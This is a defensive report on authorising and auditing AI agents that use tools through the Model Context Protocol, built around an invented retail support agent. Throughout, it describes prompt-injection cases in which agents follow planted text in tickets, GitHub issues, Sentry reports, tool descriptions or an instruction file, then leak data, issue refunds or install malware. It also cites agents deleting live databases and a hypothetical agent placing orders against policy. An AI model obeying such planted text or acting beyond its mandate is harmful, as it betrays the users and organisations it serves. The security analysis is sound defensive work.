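# Governing what AI agents may do and read through the Model Context Protocol: identities, tool limits, data limits and audit

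## How an agent uses outside tools, and whose authority it acts on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling other software. It may read a file, query a database or send a message, and it uses each result to help choose its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which AI applications find and use outside tools and data. Its maintainers compare it to a USB-C port, one connector that fits many devices. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began work on it in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released it as open source that November. The protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The specification has had five dated versions, the latest from 28 July 2026.

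Use of the protocol has grown quickly. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of the protocol's software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers, in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from just over 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since an automated build can fetch the same library many times a day. Figures on actual calls are scarcer, but they also show growth. ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP calls in August 2026 as in January, according to *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

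Agents also have many servers to connect to. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, a third-party tracker, listed 78,140 on 5 December 2026, though ten of them accounted for about 65% of the installs it could measure. Anthropic's own directory for Claude had just over 950 servers in July, according to the company's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a research review, cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A rising share of those tools take actions.

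### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program, a code editor or a company's support console. For each outside service it uses, the host creates one MCP client, which communicates with exactly one MCP server, a program that offers tools and data. In the official overview by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, for example, the code editor Visual Studio Code creates one client for the error-tracking service Sentry and another for a server that reads local files.

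A server can offer tools, which are functions such as a database query or a file operation. It can also offer resources, which are data such as the contents of a file, and prompts, which are reusable templates for working with the model. Tools are the main concern for anyone setting limits. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes them as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, based on the conversation so far.

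Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should receive only the context it needs and should not see the whole conversation or other servers. The full history stays with the host, which also enforces security policy and handles consent. This keeps the servers apart from one another, but results from all of them can still end up in the same model context inside the host, where a stranger's complaint may appear a few lines from a customer's home address.

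Servers can be local or remote. A client starts a local server as a subprocess on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams (stdio). A remote server is an independent process that clients reach over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and it usually serves many of them. Authorization is optional for both. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), remote servers that support authorization should follow a scheme based on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access to an account without handing over the password. Local servers should take their credentials from the environment in which they run. Running a server locally does not limit what it can access. Surapani and colleagues cite research in which MCP servers frequently ran with broad access to the machine.

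### The support agent

In this invented example, Alice works in customer support at an online retailer. A customer has opened a ticket asking for a refund on a damaged order. Alice asks the company's support agent to prepare a refund recommendation and draft a reply. She will decide on the refund and send the reply herself. The agent is connected to three MCP servers, which together expose 18 tools.

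| Server | Tools the task needs | Other tools on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | `read_ticket` | `search_tickets`, `add_note`, `assign_ticket`, `close_ticket`, `delete_ticket` |
| Customer database | `read_customer`, `read_order` | `search_customers`, `update_customer`, `export_customers`, `issue_refund`, `delete_customer` |
| E-mail | `draft_email` | `send_email`, `search_mailbox`, `forward_email`, `delete_email` |

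The task needs four tools, so the other 14 are unnecessary. It also concerns only one of the 200,000 customers in the database. MCP provides places where the retailer can limit the tools and customer records available to the agent, but someone has to set those limits.

### One tool call from start to finish

Before the agent can read the ticket, the host needs a list of the available tools. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The server may tailor the list to the permissions that accompany the request, for example by omitting `issue_refund` when the caller has no refund rights. The host merges the lists from all three servers and makes the result available to the model.

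The model now has Alice's request and the tool descriptions in its context, and it produces a short structured output containing the tool name `read_ticket` and the argument `ticket_id: 4821`. This output has no effect outside the model until the host intercepts it, works out which server offers the tool, and passes the call to the matching client. The host can also ask Alice before passing on the call. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them. Because these are recommendations ("should"), not requirements, an agent that runs overnight with nobody watching can still comply with the protocol.

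The client then sends the call. Over HTTP it looks roughly like this, with some fields left out:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer (access token)
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: read_ticket
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "read_ticket",
            "arguments": {"ticket_id": "4821"}}}
```

The ticket server must validate the input and apply its access controls. If the call passes these checks, the server fetches the ticket and returns its text. If the call fails, for instance because ticket 4821 does not exist, the server returns an error message that the model can use to correct and retry the call. A server can also request more input, such as a confirmation from the user, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached.

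Last, the host adds the result to the model's context. The context now contains both Alice's instruction and the customer's verbatim complaint, and the model uses both to produce the next call, presumably `read_customer`. The cycle repeats until the draft is ready, which takes at least four calls for Alice's one-sentence instruction.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Earlier versions of MCP opened with a handshake between client and server, and over HTTP a session identifier could link the later messages. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of both. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and it should also carry the client's name. A client can send a `server/discover` request, which every server must answer, to learn what a server supports, but it can also make calls without doing so first. Any copy of a server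 can now handle any request, so operators can add capacity without shared session storage.

A server that has to remember something between calls now returns an explicit identifier. For example, `draft_email` might return a draft number, which the model passes back to revise the text. Having that number should not count as proof that the caller may access the draft. The Model Context Protocol specification advises servers that require authentication to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the identifier.

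The new headers matter more for governance. As the example request shows, the method and the tool name now travel in HTTP headers as well as in the message body. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement, this helps gateways, which are services between MCP clients and servers that all tool calls pass through. A gateway can now allow `read_ticket` and block `delete_ticket` without reading the message body.

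A gateway that reads only the headers cannot confirm that they match the message body, which they copy only in part and which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) treats as the source of truth. A faulty or hostile client could write `read_ticket` in the header and `delete_ticket` in the body. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to reject the mismatch, so the gateway depends on the server behind it to do so. It also cannot tell which of the 200,000 customers a `read_customer` call concerns, unless the server's developers have marked that argument for copying into a header. Gateways cannot check local servers' calls this way, because the transport described in the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has no headers.

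### Identities, tokens and permissions

Alice wants the customer record, but a program makes the request. Software usually makes such requests under a non-human identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to software, such as a service account, an API key (a secret string that a program presents to a service) or an agent's own identity. Companies have used these for a long time. For example, the retailer might run a nightly billing job under a service account with read access to orders. People can read the job's code to see what it does with that access, and it does the same thing every night.

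An agent is different because it chooses its operations at run time. Its permissions set an outer limit, but no code specifies which of the 18 tools it will call for ticket 4821, or in what order. Text written outside the retailer, including the ticket itself, also influences the choice. Surapani and colleagues also point out that the agent can do more when someone adds a tool to a server, even if nobody changes the agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege (no more access than the job requires) for an agent whose actions may not be fully predictable at deployment.

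Two checks apply to any request. Authentication establishes who or what is making it, and authorization determines whether it is allowed. The support agent can prove its identity and still not be authorized to call `export_customers`. The client name in an MCP request does not authenticate the client, because the client fills in that field itself. The protocol's designers meant the field for debugging and compatibility.

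Remote MCP servers that use the protocol's authorization scheme rely on access tokens. An access token is a credential, usually short-lived, that a program presents to a service to show what it may do. An authorization server issues the token, either after consent or under a policy. Each token has an audience, which is the one service it is meant for, and an MCP server must refuse tokens meant for any other service. The token also carries scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Scopes tend to be coarse. For example, `customers:read` would cover all 200,000 customers, not only the one on Alice's ticket.

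A credential can also represent Alice in two different ways. In delegation, the agent acts for her under a grant that names both of them, and the database's log can show that the support agent read a record on Alice's behalf. In impersonation, the agent uses Alice's own credential, so the database receives a request that looks like hers. If a record then leaks, the log identifies Alice as the person who read it, even though she may never have requested it.

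Some agents sign in with a person's own API key. On the MCP server of PostHog, an analytics company, personal API keys account for 16.1% of agent sign-ins and OAuth for the other 83.9%, according to PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*. The split could be very different elsewhere, because this is one company's server and its users are mostly developers. A personal key identifies only its owner. Under OAuth, the client has its own identifier, but that alone does not guarantee that downstream systems receive a record of who acted for whom.

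### The chain of principals

Alice and the agent are not the only parties whose authority counts. A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority counts in deciding whether an action is allowed, and Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers. At the retailer they look like this:

1. The user is Alice. Every later action should trace back to something she delegated.
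2. The operator is the retailer, which chose the model, connected the three servers, supplied the credentials and set the rules.
3. The main agent breaks Alice's request into steps and picks the tools.
4. A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of the work, for instance a second model that only words the reply.
5. The tool carries out the operation. This layer takes in the three servers and the systems behind them.

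The first two layers restrict each other. Alice may ask for something that the retailer forbids, and the retailer may have connected tools that Alice has no right to use. The task restricts both. Alice's account might allow her to issue refunds, and the retailer might let the agent issue them for other staff, but on this ticket she asked only for a recommendation. The agent is therefore not allowed to call `issue_refund`, even though checking her permissions and the agent's would not rule it out.

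Surapani and colleagues also separate the path of authority from the path of information. Authority runs down the list from Alice towards the tools and should shrink on the way, while information runs back up from the tools into the model's context. The customer who wrote the ticket has given the agent no authority over the retailer's systems, but her words reach the model through `read_ticket` and affect what it does next.

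For this reason, the model's choice of a tool cannot count as permission to use it. The model proposes an action, and another component must decide whether the principals behind the action have authorised it. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable at judging their own authority, not that they are malicious, but that is reason enough for another component to decide. The protocol does not specify which component this should be. Hosts enforce policy and servers must have "proper access controls", but each deployment must decide what is proper. For ticket 4821, a proper check would compare the customer number in the `read_customer` call with the one on the ticket. A token with the scope `customers:read` does not show whether the two match, so the retailer has to build the comparison into a component that has both numbers.

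## How delegated tool use enlarges the attack surface

If the retailer never builds that comparison, the support agent can look up any customer in the database while it works on ticket 4821. An identity's reach is all the tools and data it can use with its credentials. The support agent's reach is 18 tools and 200,000 customer records, while Alice's task needs only four tools and one customer's record.

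An attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can enter or influence a system. The support agent adds to the retailer's attack surface because it reads text that strangers wrote while holding credentials for everything it can reach.

The agent has access to 4.5 times as many tools and 200,000 times as many customers as the task needs, and these excesses multiply. The customer database server offers seven tools, each of which can act on any of the 200,000 customers, so there are 1.4 million combinations of tool and customer. The task uses two of them, `read_customer` and `read_order` for the customer on the ticket.

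| What the retailer limits on the database server | Tools | Customers | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 200,000 | 1,400,000 |
| Tools only | 2 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Customers only | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the retailer only removes the five unneeded tools, the agent can still read every customer's record. If it only limits which customers the agent can reach, the seven remaining combinations include deleting the record of the customer who complained. Counting combinations is crude because it gives a deletion the same weight as a read. Across all three servers, ten of the 14 unneeded tools change or send something, and the other four search or export.

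### Stolen tokens and standing privilege

Standing privilege is access that an identity holds all the time, whether or not its current task needs it. If the agent's token for the database server carries every scope, a thief who copies it can use all seven tools on the records of all 200,000 customers until the token expires or someone revokes it. The thief can call the server directly, without involving the model, the host or Alice. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists leaked logs, memory scraping and interception on the local machine as ways to obtain such a token.

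Tokens this broad can come from a default. When a client first connects without a token, the server should specify which scopes to request. If it doesn't, the Model Context Protocol specification has the client request every scope in the server's published list. The rationale is that a general-purpose client rarely has information about what a given scope is for, so the authorization server and the user should decide at the consent screen. The protocol's designers meant the list to hold only the minimum for basic use, but their security guide identifies publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. At a retailer that makes this mistake, Alice may on her first morning grant permission to delete customers, because the consent screen shows it with everything else. Revoking the token later interrupts every task that depends on it.

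An agent with excess privileges can do harm even without an attacker. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, cites production agents that deleted live databases by mistake. They could do this only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

### One service account for many users

The database server might sign in to the database with a single service account for the whole support team. That account needs the combined rights of everyone who uses it, or some of them could not do their jobs.

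Bob is a temporary employee who may see orders only from his region. He asks the agent about a customer elsewhere. The server sends the query under the service account, which has permission to read the record, so the database returns it. Bob controls only his prompt, but he gets the same access as his most senior colleague. The database log records the service account rather than Bob.

Here the server has permission to read the record but cannot detect that Bob does not. This makes it a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The protocol's security guide also applies the term to a narrower flaw, in which an MCP proxy lets an attacker's client benefit from a user's earlier consent.

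A remote server that uses MCP's authorization scheme can receive a token tied to Alice, and the security guide recommends taking the user's identity from the verified token. Schneider, in *Why MCP security is different*, traces the problem to the protocol, saying it does not inherently carry the user's identity from the host to the server. That is too strong as a general statement, but it does describe a server that ignores the identity in the token and queries the database under a shared account, or a local server with one key in its environment.

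### Prompt injection as misuse of authority

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. At the retailer, the attacker could be anyone who can open a ticket. They need no account on the retailer's internal systems and control only the text of the complaint. Suppose the complaint about the damaged order ends by asking the assistant to refund a second order. The model reads that request along with Alice's instruction and may propose a call to `issue_refund`.

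Checks on Alice's permissions and the agent's would both allow the call, because neither looks at where the request for a second refund came from. Surapani and colleagues therefore classify prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of language models. The agent is the confused deputy this time, because it uses the authority of the user, at the top of the chain of principals, to follow instructions in text from a tool, at the bottom.

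Stronger authentication would not help, because an agent with perfect credentials can depart from its mandate the moment after it authenticates (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026, *AI Identity*).

The damage a planted instruction can do depends on the agent's tools. As Stein explains, access to the open web makes an agent more likely to encounter planted instructions, but it can carry them out only if it has tools that can take actions. If the support agent had just the four tools it needs, the planted line could still distort the refund recommendation or put an odd sentence into the draft reply, and Alice might not notice. But the line could not cause a refund, because the agent would have no tool for issuing one.

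### Misleading and altered tool descriptions

The model also reads each tool's description, which the server's operator writes. A dishonest operator, or someone who has taken over an honest operator's server, can therefore attack through the description.

Suppose the retailer adds a parcel-tracking server run by an outside company. The description of its one tool includes an instruction to send the customer's full address and order history with each lookup. The model does so, and the company receives the data as arguments in a call that looks routine. The description can also mention tools on other servers. Because the model receives every server's tool list together, a sentence in the parcel company's description can influence how the model uses `send_email`.

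Reviewing the description before connecting helps only while the text stays the same. Schneider notes that the operator of a remote server can change it at any time without the user doing anything. A local server normally arrives as a package, so a new description requires an update that the user installs. The user can then compare the two versions, though Schneider thinks few people do.

### Reading on one server and sending on another

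An instruction planted in the ticket can also make the agent combine tools, for example to look up other customers and e-mail their details to an address in the complaint. The agent's permissions allow both the database read and the e-mail, so neither the customer database nor the e-mail server can detect the leak by checking the call it receives. A sequence of permitted calls can thus exceed what Alice authorised, which is known as authorization drift.

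In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta".

The support agent has all of these. Seven of its 18 tools return private data, and two, `send_email` and `forward_email`, can send it outside the company. Either sending tool can be combined with any of the seven, which makes 14 pairs. Removing the two sending tools eliminates all 14. If the retailer instead removed the other 12 unneeded tools and kept those two, six pairs would remain.

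Data can also leave the retailer by routes other than the two e-mail tools. Every call to the outside parcel-tracking server sends data out, even though the tool's name suggests a simple lookup. An attacker could also hide information in the draft reply and hope that Alice sends it without reading it closely.

### Credentials beside local servers

An engineer at the retailer wants to try the support agent on a laptop and installs a local copy of the database server. For that server to work, the laptop must hold a valid key to the customer database.

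The Model Context Protocol security guide describes several routes of attack. An attacker can publish a server package containing malicious code, or insert a harmful startup command into the client's configuration. A malicious web page may also be able to contact a local server left running without protection. Code that arrives by either of the first two routes runs with the client's privileges, so it can often read whatever the engineer running the client can read, including keys for other systems.

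The attacker can then query the database without going through the agent, so the host's confirmation prompts and any limits on the agent's tools no longer apply. Only limits on the key itself or checks inside the database can still restrict the query.

### Six authorization failures in MCP

Otsuka and colleagues compile six authorization failures from earlier work on threats to agents. One of their main sources is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software security risks. Applied to the retailer, the failures are:

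1. **No authentication for individual tools.** Once the agent has authenticated to the database server, it can call all seven tools there.
2. **Confused deputy.** The tools share the server's own privileges, so an attacker can turn a harmless-looking call into a sensitive operation.
3. **Concentration of privilege.** Whoever takes over the database server gains the permissions of every tool on it.
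4. **Fragmented audit.** Each server keeps its own log, and no single record connects Alice's request to the calls that followed.
5. **Overly broad discovery.** The model sees `delete_customer` and its arguments even when no task calls for them, and planted text can refer to them.
6. **No link between a call and its authorization.** The call to `read_customer` carries no verifiable reference to Alice's request or to the policy that allowed it.

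OWASP's own list covers similar risks in its entry on identity and privilege abuse, which includes exploiting delegation chains. The list gives guidance on reducing each risk but does not define an identity protocol. OWASP also publishes a list of risks for non-human identities in general. The 2025 edition includes excessive privileges, long-lived secrets and the reuse of one identity across several applications.

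Some of the six failures depend more on the deployment than on the protocol. A server can avoid overly broad discovery by tailoring its tool list to the caller. Concentration of privilege depends on how many tools the retailer puts behind one server and which account that server uses.

### Does one login open every tool?

The claim about individual tools matters most when judging a deployment, because if it were true of MCP in general, a retailer could restrict an agent only by splitting its tools across many servers or placing a gateway in front of them.

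The Model Context Protocol specification lets a server require one scope for `read_customer` and another for `issue_refund`. When a token lacks the scope for an operation, the server should refuse the call with an error that names the missing scope. The client can then request that scope, a process called step-up authorization. The specification also allows the required scopes to depend on the arguments, so a 500-dollar refund could need a scope that a 20-dollar refund does not.

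But the standard only recommends these refusals, and it makes authorization as a whole optional, so a developer can validate the token, run whichever tool the client names and still believe that the server meets the standard. Otsuka and colleagues' claim holds for a server built this way.

The software libraries have made this outcome more likely. In the GitHub issue *Server SDK support for scope challenges on tool calls*, pcarleton reported that server developers had no convenient way to declare the scopes a tool needs, even though the specification already supported the refusal. In March 2026, SamMorrowDrums proposed code that would check each tool's declared scopes before running it (*feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)*). Without such support, developers have to write the check themselves.

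Connecting to an MCP server therefore gives access to every tool only if the server's developers allow it. Buyers can't tell whether they do from a statement that the server "supports MCP authorization". Even with scopes for individual tools, the support agent would still have access to every other customer's record, which is most of the access it doesn't need.

### Breaches and exposures

The largest documented case involved Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to export large volumes of data from these customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker then searched the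 data for passwords and cloud keys that might give access to further systems. Because the tokens were valid, the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Salesloft traced the theft to an intruder who had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either one. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while in September The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact.

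In the Drift breach, one supplier held standing credentials for hundreds of customers, so a single intrusion reached them all. The attack ran through ordinary OAuth integrations rather than MCP, but an MCP deployment can store tokens in the same way. The breach also shows that narrower access limits damage. The attacker used other Drift tokens to read e-mail in Google Workspace, but Larsen and colleagues found that these could open only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift.

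Asana, a project management software company, had a data exposure in its MCP server without any attacker. The company released the server on 1 May 2025, apparently with a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users at another. It found the bug on 4 June and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), a security company that reviewed Asana's disclosure, reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the exposed data. Asana put the number of affected customers at roughly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*, out of more than 130,000 paying customers. The fault lay in how the shared server separated customers, so an organisation could have restricted its own agents well and still been exposed.

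On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a more recent, real attack that used an instruction file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Developers use such files to explain how a project works, so coding agents look for them and follow them. This one contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration and install malicious software, but Forever's product blocked the installation before any of that software ran.

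Nobody knew how the file had reached the folder. Forever's researchers showed that a website could have put it there without a click, but not that this happened on this computer. When they ran the original file on an isolated machine, OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed it and ran the malicious software. They also reproduced the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code. Forever reports, from monitoring its customers, that about half of them run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. This is weak evidence about companies in general, because it covers only Forever's customers and Forever sells protection against this kind of attack.

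### Demonstrations

Researchers have shown other attacks under controlled conditions. These establish that an attack works, not how often anyone uses it.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated a leak through the official MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code. The researchers planted instructions in an issue, a kind of public comment, on a public repository. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look at the issues, the agent followed the instructions and disclosed data from the owner's private repositories. The agent could read both the public and private repositories because the server worked with the owner's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

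This closely matches the support ticket case, since the attacker could write in a public place and the agent could also read a private one. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers considered the problem architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code. A careful user could have stopped the leak by checking each action, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow". Approval prompts could easily become a formality in a busy support team too.

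In June 2026 Tenet Security gave a similar demonstration with the error-tracking service Sentry. The researchers submitted a fake error report from outside, and a developer's coding agent read it through a Sentry MCP server and followed the instructions in it, as Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes. This was more serious than the GitHub demonstration because the agent ran the researchers' code on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. Agents did so even when told to ignore such text, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. A retailer that tells its agent "never obey instructions in tickets" would be relying on the kind of safeguard that failed here.

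### How large the surface is

Nobody has a full count of what agents can reach. The best public evidence on tools is Stein's collection of 177,436 tools from MCP servers published on GitHub and the server directory Smithery. Stein sorted them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and tools that change things outside the model. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months to February 2026. Most tools in that group support work of medium consequence, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

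"Use" here means downloads, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers, which contained 42,498 of the tools. The data do not show whether anyone called a downloaded tool. The collection also covers only public servers, so it would not include a private one like the retailer's customer database. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the sample is a poor guide to customer support. The rise in tools that act is large enough that substantial error would not eliminate it, but the exact percentages are less certain.

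AI now also helps build the tools. Stein estimates that the share of new MCP servers created with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Human programming time therefore does less to slow growth in the number of tools that need review.

Figures on identities are less reliable. Otsuka and colleagues quote an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. This ratio covers all kinds of software credentials, so it does not give the number of AI agents. They also quote figures showing that 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Both percentages are second-hand and depend on which organisations were surveyed. If the retailer ran its agents on a shared key, it could not revoke the support agent's access without cutting off every other agent that used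 the key.

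## Registering agents, tool servers and credentials

Before the retailer can replace a shared key, it has to know which agents use the key. For that it needs an inventory of its agents, MCP servers and credentials, and the links between them. The links take the most work to establish, but without them nobody can tell what will stop working when someone revokes a key.

### Finding what is already running

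No single system holds the whole list. The retailer has to search from several directions and see whether the results match.

1. List the credentials. The authorization server's administrators can export every registered client and every consent still in force. Those who run the ticket system, the customer database and the mail system can list its service accounts and API keys.
2. Search laptops, shared project folders and servers for MCP configuration files, which hold the commands that start local servers and the addresses of remote ones.
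3. Look for MCP calls on the network. A proxy that can decrypt the company's traffic can identify remote servers by the July 2026 revision's `Mcp-Method` header.
4. Compare the sign-ins in each system's log with the first three lists, and trace every one that has no match.

Local servers are the easiest to miss, because their calls stay on one machine and never appear in step 3. The engineer who installed a local copy of the database server would have a configuration entry roughly like this:

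```
{"mcpServers": {
  "customer-db": {
    "command": "npx",
    "args": ["retailer-db-server@1.4.0"],
    "env": {"DB_KEY": "(the key itself)"}}}}
```

The entry gives the package, its version and the key. File names and labels vary between clients, so the search has to cover each client staff use. NIST's 27 August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, warns that keys are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. The inventory should therefore hold only an identifier for each key, because a copy would give thieves another place to find the key.

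If the search misses the file, step 4 can still reveal the server, because the server's queries reach the database. Those queries would appear in the log under a familiar account, so the retailer has to compare machine addresses as well as account names.

The retailer can then join the findings, with one row for each connection:

| Agent | MCP server | Credential the agent presents | Account the server uses |
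|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Tickets | Access token | `ticket-app` |
| Support agent | Customer database | Access token | `support-db` |
| Support agent | E-mail | Access token | `mail-app` |
| Trial copy on the engineer's laptop | Local copy of the database server | None | `support-db` |

Each remote connection involves two credentials, and an inventory of only the agent's tokens would miss the account that opens the data. Here `support-db` appears twice, so if someone steals the laptop and the retailer changes that account's key, the support agent also loses access to the database. A separate account for the laptop, preferably on a test database, would prevent this.

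### The record for each agent

The inventory shows what an agent can reach. The retailer also needs a record of what it has approved, so that it can compare the two. The record for the support agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Carol, customer support manager |
| Purpose | Prepare refund recommendations and draft replies for open tickets |
| Permitted users | Support staff, each for the tickets assigned to them |
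| Permitted tools | `read_ticket`, `read_customer`, `read_order`, `draft_email` |
| Data sources | The current ticket, and the record and orders of the customer on it |
| Identity | Its own, acting under authority delegated by the signed-in user |
| Credential lifetime | 15 minutes for access tokens |
| Approved versions | The model, the host, the three servers and the four tool descriptions |
| State | Active |
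| Review date | 1 March 2027 |

The purpose has to be narrow enough to exclude some actions. "Help the support team" would cover issuing refunds, which the wording above does not. The 15-minute lifetime estimates how long one ticket takes, and a shorter lifetime gives a thief less time to use a stolen token.

Each agent's owner should be a person rather than a team mailbox, because someone has to decide whether the agent still needs a tool. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team connects through an existing service account to meet a deadline. The agent has broad permissions and no named sponsor. Within two weeks it has placed orders against company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. A busy team could take each of the shortcuts in this example.

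Some organisations will want more fields. The research site ABT Labs describes an entry that also lists an accountable executive and the agent's risk tier. Under its approach, agents without an entry get no credentials. Each MCP server needs its own, shorter record listing its operator, the version running, the tools it offers and the account it uses.

Filling in the record does not restrict the agent. If Carol lists four approved tools but the agent's token still gives access to all 18, the agent can use tools she did not approve, and her list only makes the discrepancy visible.

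### Choosing an identity

The identity field affects both what the logs can show and what the retailer can shut off.

| Identity | What the receiving system sees | What the retailer can revoke separately | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's delegated authority | Alice, with the support agent acting for her | Alice's grant to this agent | A user is present, and that user's rights should limit the agent |
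| The agent's own identity | The agent alone | That agent's access | Scheduled work with no user present |
| A shared service account | The account alone | Nothing smaller than the account | An older system accepts nothing else |

Delegation suits ticket 4821. The token identifies the user, so the database server can refuse when Bob asks about a customer outside his region. The retailer can also withdraw Alice's grant without affecting Bob's. The agent still needs its own identity, because the grant must identify both Alice and the agent acting for her.

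An agent that uses Alice's password or personal key is impersonating her. NIST says in its August post that this has quickly become common. Running an agent under her account on her laptop has much the same effect.

Suppose the retailer also runs an agent at 2 a.m. every day, when nobody is signed in, to sort new tickets by urgency and assign them. The agent should have its own identity, with access to only `search_tickets` and `assign_ticket`. If it used a saved token from Alice instead, her name would be on work she never requested, and the job would fail when she left the company.

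Only the agent's own permissions limit its access, because there is no user whose rights could narrow it further. Anyone who can start the job or edit its instructions can use those permissions, so the "permitted users" field should list them. The sorter needs a separate record even if it runs the same model and code as the support agent.

A shared account is hardest to justify when the retailer could use separate ones. If an old order system accepts only service accounts, the retailer can reserve one for each agent, which in practice gives the agent its own identity. If the system allows only one account, the MCP server in front of it has to check each user's rights and record their name, because the order system cannot.

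Even with delegation, the record should also list the account that the server uses, here `support-db`. Otherwise, a reader will assume that Alice's name appears in the database log.

Companies responding to a NIST request for information on agent security largely argued for separate agent identities. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those favouring unique credentials, narrowly scoped authorization and revocation at machine speed. Okta's support is unsurprising because it sells identity management.

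### Proving an identity without a stored secret

An agent with its own identity has to prove that identity to other systems. A stored API key is weak proof because anyone who copies it can use it. A workload is a running program, such as the support agent's process, and workload identity replaces the stored key with evidence from the platform the program runs on.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for issuing such identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list the pair as one way to identify and authenticate agents. At the retailer it would work like this:

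1. An administrator registers a rule that a process running under a certain system account, from a certain software image, is `spiffe://retailer.example/support-agent`.
2. A SPIRE helper program on the machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it is running on, for instance with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The support agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting a password or key.
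4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and compares the answer with the rule.
5. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate with its name and the private key that goes with it. The helper renews them before they expire.

The agent now holds a secret for a short time, but nobody had to put it in a configuration file. Large cloud providers offer a similar service for programs that run on their machines. The retailer attaches an identity to the program, the provider issues short-lived tokens on request, and other services verify the provider's signature on those tokens.

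Both methods require trust in the platform. An intruder who controls the machine can obtain the agent's identity, and so can a malicious package if the rule covers everything that runs in the same container. The platform may also have less reliable evidence on a laptop. NIST reports a widespread belief that cloud deployments will be more secure in this respect, partly because they can use security hardware, but it expects local agents to persist. It recommends running local agents in a hardened environment or a sandbox, which limits what they can access.

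Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which program is calling. The support agent gets its certificate at startup and presents the same one whether it is acting for Alice or Bob. If the database server accepted the certificate alone, it would treat their requests the same way, so it also needs a token that names the user. The authorization server issues that token separately.

### From registration to retirement

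A new agent starts in the registered state. Carol has filled in its record and reviewers can test it, but it cannot get credentials for live systems. Approval makes the agent active. Suspension cuts off its access but keeps its settings, so that staff can investigate and later restore the agent. Retirement is permanent. The retailer deletes the agent's credentials but keeps its record, and never gives its name to another agent, because past log entries still refer to that name.

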